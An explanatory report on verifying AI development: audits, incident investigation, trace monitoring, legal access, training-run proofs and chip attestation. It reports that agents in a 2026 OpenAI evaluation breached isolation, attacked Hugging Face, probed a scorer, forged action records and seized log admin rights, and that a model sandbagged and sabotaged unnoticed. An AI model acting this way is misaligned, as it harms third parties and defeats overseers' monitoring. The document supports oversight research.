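The regulator in this example also needs its own copy of the final code. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a product from the author's own company that keeps a chained log of what AI agents do. The log uses a keyed hash, so an intruder without the secret key can't rebuild the chain after changing an entry. However, the design assumes that a trusted operator holds the key. A dishonest operator could edit an old entry and recompute every code after it. Quadri criticises the audit logs in existing monitoring products because they serve the operator internally and give third parties nothing to check. The first version of KYA partly shares this weakness because only the operator can verify its chain, although Quadri describes a way to add outside notarisation later.

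### Audits and levels of assurance

If the company allows it, an auditor can look for outside evidence that a log lacks. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and the intermediate values it computes. An auditor may also need a version of the model without its safety filters, to see what it could do if they failed. Access to the model doesn't show how the company trained it or who approved its release, so auditors also need documents, compute records and interviews with staff.

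*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on the company's own statements. At the highest, the auditor should be able to rule out significant deception.

| Level | Typical length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
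|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably assists novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems or training runs | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, compute records, interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the samples | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
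| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed threshold | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

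Under the hypothetical rule, an AAL-1 auditor would have to take the company's word for the compute total and the excluded dataset. An AAL-2 auditor could check both against samples, and could also compare a statistical signature of the audited model's behaviour with that of the deployed model, which addresses the fourth clause directly. Ruling out a large undeclared run would require AAL-3, which depends on compute-accounting methods that were not ready when the paper appeared.

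Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies often change their models and filters. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when one of them changes. They admit that auditors haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

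### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's records

An incident in July 2026 tested how much outside investigators can establish from detailed records. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

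METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning traces of a single agent. By matching messages to the agents that wrote them, the investigators could reconstruct the order of events and how the agents divided up work. From these records, the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and stealing the answers appeared to be secondary.

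Reasoning traces were important to that finding. Researchers did not have them for a different episode, described in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 public posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers could tell from the posts that the agents had shared answers and ways around their restrictions, but not whether the task was part of training or testing.

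The METR team also checked whether its records were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the team estimated that its records covered a little over 90% of what the agents did there. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

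The choice of records also affected the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided 1,196 from a broader search, and the investigators substantially revised their report. An auditor who receives only records that fit the company's first account of an incident may repeat that account.

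Even in the larger dataset, more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of actions, which agents had inserted as experiments. The false records METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages but could not rule it out. A hash chain with its codes stored elsewhere would have exposed later edits, but not the false records, because those were already wrong when the system first logged them.

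Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that people took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR found no specific case of deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out.

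OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed its seven questions with METR. The questions excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. A month earlier, METR had proposed that investigators of serious incidents be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Hugging Face investigators could do neither, so they could describe the agents' reasoning in detail but could not establish where the behaviour came from.

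### Reasoning traces may become less useful

Reasoning traces help an investigator only while they reflect what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its traces were less likely to contain information that would reveal misbehaviour. Astra also had more control over what its traces contained. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the decline "substantial".

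OpenAI gives some reasons not to overinterpret this evasion. It appeared largely in tests that told the model to evade, and OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but fewer flags can mean either less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to see. OpenAI treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection and says that auditors need techniques beyond reading traces.

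Others worry more about the trend. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be inadequate for the purposes companies now use it for. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared the precedent set by Astra's reported design, a "looped" network that passes data through the same layers repeatedly. This design allows more of the computation to happen without written text. Their main concern was that competitors would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

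Records of tool calls are a partial substitute if a system outside the agent's control makes them. That system can also have flaws. In a pilot review in July and August, METR and Redwood researchers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

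### Legal duties and voluntary access

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to much of this evidence. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if those are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The provider may have to grant access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include refusing access.

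These are powers to investigate. The Act doesn't require a routine outside audit of every large general-purpose model. Its main logging duty, in Article 12, covers "high-risk" systems, such as some that employers use to select job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and under Article 19 the provider must keep the logs for at least six months. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

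The United States relies more on voluntary commitments. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said he could not know whether the incident was unprecedented because companies still report such events voluntarily. He supports bills that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to The Indian Express. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

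Some companies have also let in "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to that of its staff. In October, Anthropic gave this access to six METR researchers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator. The lowest tier does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

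OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. What an assessor may disclose can differ even within one company. METR could state in its Hugging Face report whether OpenAI had removed anything important, but in the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring it could not independently disclose redactions.

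### The objection that audits become box-ticking

Sceptics argue that companies learn to satisfy an auditor's checklist without becoming safer, and that the resulting certificate gives false comfort. Brundage and colleagues list this "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges for their own proposal. Having too few auditors can also give false comfort. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents and would inevitably leave some unread.

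Auditors reply that a checklist is most dangerous when the company controls what they see. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, follow problems beyond the original scope and interview staff about what happens in practice. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. On this view, auditors need to be present while the company trains its models and uses them internally, and a longer checklist for the final model would help little.

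Auditors also need independence from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company and that audit firms avoid depending on any single client for much of their revenue. They also want to replace the usual system in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. A supervisory body would check the auditors' work, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does for financial auditors in the United States. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposed market, but the recommendations would also restrict those organisations.

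Evaluators who can enter a company only by invitation have a reason to be tactful, however they are paid. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its analysis. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. A legal right of access, like the Commission's, removes this reason for tact but doesn't provide the staff to use that right. Findings must also be able to change what a company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions about development.

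## Can a training run be checked by replay or by proof?

Each update in a training run follows from the previous weights, the batch of data and the settings. A verifier who has all three can repeat the update and check whether the result matches. Alternatively, the developer can prove cryptographically that it did the calculation correctly, without revealing any of the three. Replay takes much less computation, but either someone outside the developer's control has to handle its secrets, or software on the developer's machines has to be trustworthy.

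### Saving a run for replay

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out the basic method of replay. They designed it to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check work done on other people's computers. The prover does four things:

1. It draws random starting weights from a declared distribution. If it starts from an existing model, it supplies a proof-of-learning for that model too.
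2. It saves a checkpoint of the weights every k updates.
3. For each update, it records which training examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the step size.
4. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes or timestamps it.

The hashes are cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix data or weights at a given time without revealing them. The developer can therefore keep its data private until the verifier asks for particular batches. If the developer then supplies different data, the hashes won't match.

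The verifier first runs a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. It then measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and picks the largest jumps in each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. For each jump, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k updates with the recorded batches, and accepts the result if

d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

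Here W′ is the weights the verifier computed, W is the weights in the record, d is the distance between them, and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues chose the largest jumps because honest updates tend to be small and a forger's approximations should be easiest to see in large ones.

The experiments used small image-recognition networks trained for 200 epochs of 390 updates, or 78,000 updates in all. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 39 updates and the verifier replayed the updates between one pair of consecutive checkpoints in each epoch, the verifier would repeat 7,800 updates, a tenth of the run. More frequent checkpoints would reduce that work but take more storage. For a model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the weights in each checkpoint take up about 810 gigabytes.

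### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Two honest runs of the same training program rarely give exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, each 4 is lost to rounding and the answer is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A modern AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and small differences in timing.

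The differences are tiny in one update, but they grow because the next update starts from slightly different weights. Jia and colleagues measured this on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. When they replayed single updates, the largest error was about 0.001. When they replayed the whole run from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order, the error was about 0.96, so the replayed model ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the error to about 0.57 for one network, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

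A verifier therefore has to replay short segments and accept small discrepancies. The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest replay and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. One option suggested in the paper is the average size of a few gradient updates. But any result within the tolerance passes, so a successful check shows only that the declared computation is close to the real one. That may be enough to settle who trained a model. It is weaker evidence of compliance with the second clause of the hypothetical rule, which excludes a named dataset, because a few batches of forbidden data might change the weights by less than the tolerance.

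Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computing as honest training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) reports that later researchers nevertheless forged records that passed the original check. It adds that the methods available at the time relied on rules of thumb and had no proof of security.

### How many segments to check

A verifier can also choose segments at random, which keeps the developer from knowing in advance which ones it will have to defend. The chance of finding at least one false segment is then easy to calculate. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, the probability is

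P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments are false, 300 random checks find at least one about 95% of the time. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, they find one about 3% of the time.

| False segments | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

These figures hold only if the verifier recognises every false segment it replays. If half of those segments fall within the tolerance, the 95% in the first row drops to about 78%.

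Sampling is therefore better suited to checking the rule's first clause, which caps compute, than its second. A developer that hid half of its computation would need a record that went from random weights to the finished model in half the real number of updates. Such a record should contain either many false segments or a few conspicuously large jumps. An excluded dataset, by contrast, could fit into a handful of batches, which a sample might miss.

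### Replay for regulators

Shavit adapted proof-of-learning for a regulator or foreign government that wants to know what a company did with its chips. This is harder than settling an ownership dispute because a developer under investigation can base a false record on the true record of the run, while someone who steals a model has only its finished weights. The developer may also be willing to spend more on a false record than the training cost.

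Shavit proposes collecting evidence from the chips. At random moments, a chip's built-in software, called firmware, pauses the chip, takes a snapshot of the part of the model's weights held in its memory, and computes a hash of the snapshot. The developer keeps the snapshot, and the hash stays in protected memory on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. For every run, the developer also keeps a training transcript containing the data in the order of use, the settings and a series of checkpoints.

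An inspector later reads the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer must produce the snapshot and a transcript that leads to it, and the verifier replays parts of the transcript. Shavit thinks it would plausibly be very difficult for a developer to construct a second believable transcript that ended in the same weights, but lists proving this as an open problem.

Developers won't want to give verifiers their data and weights, so Shavit proposes a jointly trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. The developer then loads the transcript into the cluster, where software checks it against the hashes, replays the chosen segments and tests whether the run followed the rule. For the hypothetical rule, that software could add up the compute and search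 the data for the excluded dataset. Shavit concedes that such clusters may be hard to maintain, since they must be able to reproduce training done on the developer's own hardware.

A developer could also commit to its settings and data order before training starts. It could not then tailor a transcript to a snapshot, because the snapshot would not exist yet. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. It is therefore least helpful for the third clause, which limits a safety cost during reinforcement learning.

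The number of chips to inspect rises in proportion to the number the company owns and falls as the size of the run increases. A run of about 10^25 FLOP that finishes in 30 days would occupy about 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed, or just under 4% of the stock of a company that owns 100,000. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips involved would hold at least one after a month. Inspecting about 63 chips a month, or 771 a year, would then detect the run with 90% probability. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and detecting a run of that size in the same company would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

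The guarantee covers only runs that use at least twice the permitted compute, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold isn't evidence of a violation. Shavit also estimated how much inspection it would take to look for a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021.

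### Fingerprints at every update

Full checkpoints are too large to save at every update. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) replace most of them with small fingerprints. Their method is meant for machine-learning researchers, who often can't afford to repeat one another's training runs.

Before and after each update, their system multiplies the weights by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes the much smaller result. It also hashes the batch of data and the optimiser state (running totals that many training programs keep alongside the weights). It adds each record to a hash chain. The system fixes the hashes for an update before a random number determines whether it will replay that update.

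The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to alter the weights between updates. Some alterations would leave the fingerprint unchanged, but Liu and Sharma prove that these must affect many weights at once, so random checks of individual weights are more likely to find them. To detect a false update, the system replays it with the same compiled program on the trainer's own hardware, which should avoid much of the variation between different machines.

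In the main tests, the system replayed 1% of updates. At that rate, it has a 1% chance of replaying any given false update and about a 95% chance of replaying at least one of 300. A developer that needed only a few false updates would therefore probably avoid detection, however long the run was.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 19% longer than normal and used at most 11% more memory. The system almost always detected added, removed or substituted training data once the amount reached levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The researchers also tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint revealed every altered version they tested.

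These are good results for replay, but the largest model tested is hundreds of times smaller than the biggest that companies train today. Security also depends on the attestor, a small program that signs the records on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate this program. In theory, a cryptographic proof could show that the attestor ran correctly, but for speed the practical version relies on code scrambled to make it hard to analyze. That may be adequate for the use they propose, a public leaderboard of research models. A government checking a rival state would have much less reason to accept it, because the rival would control the machine and could employ experts to study the code.

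### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer first commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights. It then proves that it knows data and weights that match those commitments, and that the declared training procedure turns the starting weights into the final ones. The verifier learns nothing else about the data or weights and doesn't need to repeat the training.

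To build the proof, the developer turns each update into a very large set of equations covering every multiplication and addition, then encodes the numbers in them as polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so if even one equation fails, a test at a random point will almost certainly reveal it. This is a major advantage over replay, which can easily miss one false segment in 10,000.

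To prove a training run, the developer must prove the forward pass, backward pass and change of weights in every update, so the proving time grows with the length of the run (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *zkLLMPoT*). Most proof systems also work only with whole numbers, so the developer has to convert its weights and data to scaled integers and use large lookup tables for operations such as exponentials. Because the chips used rounded decimals, the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one they performed.

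Proofs of training have advanced quickly from small statistical models to neural networks, but the networks are still small or the proofs cover only part of training. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that sorts items into two classes. One phase took the prover under ten minutes and another close to an hour. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) introduced Kaizen, which combines the proofs of successive updates into one. The final proof is under two megabytes however many updates it covers, and a verifier can check it in a fraction of a second. VeriLoRA, a more recent system, handles language models but proves only fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while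 the large base model stays fixed.

| System | What the proof covers | Largest model reported | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every update, combined into one proof | About 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per update |
| VeriLoRA | One update of an adapter | 13 billion parameters, nearly all fixed | About 250 seconds per update |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds in total, from tests of separate operations |

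At 15 minutes per update, proving a run of 100,000 updates would take almost three years, even for a network thousands of times smaller than a current language model. Adapters greatly reduce the work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) sets a target of less than 250 kilobytes for the proof of each step and less than 3 megabytes for each pass through the data. But a proof of fine-tuning doesn't show how the developer trained the base model, and that earlier training usually accounts for most of the compute and data.

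To avoid the computation needed to prove each update, the zkLLMPoT system proves only how the finished model scores on a measure the auditor chooses, such as how well it predicts text or how often it refuses harmful requests. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor picks the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the score. Liang and colleagues estimated that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but they did so by adding up benchmarks of the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

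People also call this a "proof of training", although it would be equally valid for a model trained on forbidden data or with far too much compute. It could support the third clause of the rule only in part, because that clause covers the whole of reinforcement learning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of proof that are easy to confuse:

- that a committed model produced a given output
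- that the developer carried out each training update correctly
- that the training or the finished model has a particular property

A proof that a committed model produced a given output would help with the fourth clause. If the auditors recorded the commitment to the weights they examined, the company could later prove that its deployed model used the same weights. But each proof covers only one answer and would be too slow for ordinary use. One such system, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

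The closest existing work to the third clause is on differentially private training. The developer limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise, so the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. Researchers have built proofs that a developer applied both measures at every step. A regulator might want a similar proof for a safety limit, but Liang and colleagues report that the privacy proofs can take about 100 hours even for a small set of images.

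### A proposal for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose the most ambitious plan in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026). They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that existing methods are therefore impractical, but argue that a different design could add less than 10% to the developer's training costs, not counting the cost of producing the proofs.

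Their design combines replay with proof. Before training, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and model architecture. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results at every step, while a device controlled by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor then challenges randomly chosen steps. For each one, the developer repeats the calculation on its own chips and proves in zero knowledge that a sample of the operations was correct and that the results match the earlier hashes. This saves computation mainly because the proof software never has to repeat the whole step. The checks cover only a sample of the training run, so the sampling arithmetic applies again.

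The network device provides evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Without it, a developer could produce a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place.

To deal with rounding, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also require the chips to perform every addition in a fixed order, so that a replay gives exactly the same result and the verifier needs no tolerance. In tests with a model of 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips, this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Exact repetition is harder when several chips share the work of a single layer, as they often do in very large models. The available settings for it reduced the speed of communication between chips by 64% to 89%, and the researchers propose new software to avoid this loss.

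Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, instead let both the prover and the verifier round their numbers. They note that a dishonest prover can exploit the small error allowed at each check. Their proof system works back from the output to the input, one layer of the calculation at a time. They set the error limits in the opposite order, starting with the final check on the input, so an answer that is too far wrong will almost certainly exceed the limit at every check. The result is theoretical and concerns arithmetic in general. It also requires an honest prover's rounding errors to stay below a stricter limit than the one the verifier accepts.

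Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured individual parts of their proposed system, such as the overhead of exact repetition, but have not built the whole system. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until the middle of 2029, and that the system would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Both estimates depend on solving thirteen open problems listed in the paper, and a table in the paper describes the system's target values as "not yet measured". The timetable is an informed guess by people who want others to take up the work. By comparison, they estimate that chips designed specially for verification would take six to ten years.

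The first version would cover only the pretraining of "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models now use a "mixture of experts", which activates only some of the weights for each token. The proposal leaves these models for later, along with reinforcement learning and training spread across several data centres. Even if the project met its timetable, the third clause of the rule would still have no proof.

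### What a valid proof leaves open

A developer can prove everything about one training run while keeping another secret. Shavit acknowledges that companies could publish verified transcripts of their large runs without proving that they "*hadn't also* trained undisclosed models". To rule those out, a verifier has to account for the developer's other chips.

Undeclared work can also affect the declared run. A developer could secretly train a large model, use it to write training data, and then train a smaller model on that data. A proof for the smaller model could be valid and still omit most of the computation behind it. The verifier would need to know where the data came from, but a commitment to the dataset fixes its contents without showing their origin.

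A valid proof also does not show that the declared procedure was safe. If reinforcement learning rewards answers that merely sound convincing, the model may learn to mislead people even if the developer can prove that it applied those rewards correctly at every update.

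## What can chips and data centres verify or prevent?

Replay and cryptographic proof both start with material the developer provides, but hardware can supply separate evidence. A chip can sign a statement about the software it loaded, and every job leaves traces in a data centre's network traffic and power use. Engineers can also design chips that stop working unless they have permission, so hardware can enforce rules as well as provide evidence.

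### How a chip reports on itself

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's own operator. Cloud companies offer it as "confidential computing", so that customers can run private work on rented machines. For governance, its most useful feature is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report on its own state that someone elsewhere can check. NVIDIA describes this process for its Blackwell chips, and in outline it has six steps:

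1. During manufacture, the chip company fuses a private signing key into the chip, where no software can read it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and loads only approved versions. This is secure boot.
3. The hardware computes hashes, known as measurements, of the firmware and settings. The accompanying central processor (CPU) does the same for the software it loads.
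4. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements. The number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of expected values.
6. If everything matches, the verifier releases what the job needs, such as the key to an encrypted dataset.

This could support the fourth clause of the hypothetical rule, which requires the deployed model to be the audited one. The company's servers would run a small approved program that hashes the weights it loads and answers queries only if the hash matches the one the auditors recorded. A valid report that this program is running would be good evidence that users are getting the audited model, and nobody outside the company would need to see the weights.

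A valid report proves that a chip with a genuine key loaded software with particular hashes. Someone still has to read that software and work out what it does. Baker and colleagues give the example of a "training" program that copies finished weights out of its supposed training data and never trains anything. They suggest requiring every training program to have the same basic structure:

w(t+1) = w(t) + u(g(1), …, g(t)), where g(t) = ∇L(w(t))

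Here g(t) is the gradient at step t, and u is a short update rule that can use only the gradients so far. The verifier would run each part of the program separately, so that data could affect the weights only through a gradient. Any cheating would then have to be hidden in the loss calculation, so the verifier would have much less code to search.

Attestation also depends on trust in the manufacturer, which installs the keys, signs the firmware and publishes the expected measurements. For its own chips, NVIDIA even runs the service that compares the reported measurements with the expected ones. A government that suspects the manufacturer of helping a rival therefore learns little from a valid report. It could take a sample of chips apart layer by layer and scan them under an electron microscope, but that destroys them.

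The firmware and hardware must also be free of serious flaws, and their record is poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but fixing a flaw in the chip's circuits or permanent memory means replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

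Physical security is the hardest condition to meet. A cloud customer uses a TEE to protect against a careless or hacked host. In governance, the party being checked may own the building and have unlimited time alone with the chip. Ansari cites a RAND report which found that the H100's security features do not protect the chip itself from physical attack.

### From one chip to a cluster

Large training runs use thousands of chips, so attestation has to work across many of them at once. By April 2026, confidential computing on AI chips supported jobs spread over several chips. Ansari's survey of that month stated that it did not, relying on an older paper.

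| Chip generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 AI chips and 4 switches | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | 8 AI chips | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

The Hopper mode, which NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, places all eight chips in one confidential virtual machine, but NVIDIA acknowledges in its release notes that data travels between the chips unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic in hardware. In a forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported getting eight-chip systems to work. NVIDIA claims that Blackwell runs almost as fast in confidential mode as without it, and lists training among the uses.

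NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin as the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the rack's processors. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system is in production. Like Vera Rubin racks, the earlier Grace Blackwell racks hold 72 AI chips, but their CPUs do not support confidential computing. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor in this market, lists a workaround that requires customers to build and secure the operating system themselves.

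Confidential computing can now cover fine-tuning and small training runs. But a cluster of 10,000 AI chips would fill about 139 Vera Rubin racks, and a verifier would have to combine the reports from all of them and establish what passed between them. The operator could also connect compliant chips to others that report nothing. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip should require a certificate, signed by the verifier, from every chip it works with.

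The operator might also delete the report of a forbidden run. To prevent this, each chip could keep a tamper-resistant count of the reports it has produced, and the verifier could compare that count with the number of reports it received.

### Counting operations on the chip

Applying the rule's cap on training compute requires counting operations. A meter on the chip would cover machines the developer owns, which cloud billing records do not cover. Ansari compares three designs for such a meter.

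The engineer James Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls circuitry that the chip needs, and holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. To refill the allowance, the block generates a random number and a licensing authority signs it. The block then checks the signature against a public key fixed in its permanent memory. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but all of them are exposed. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

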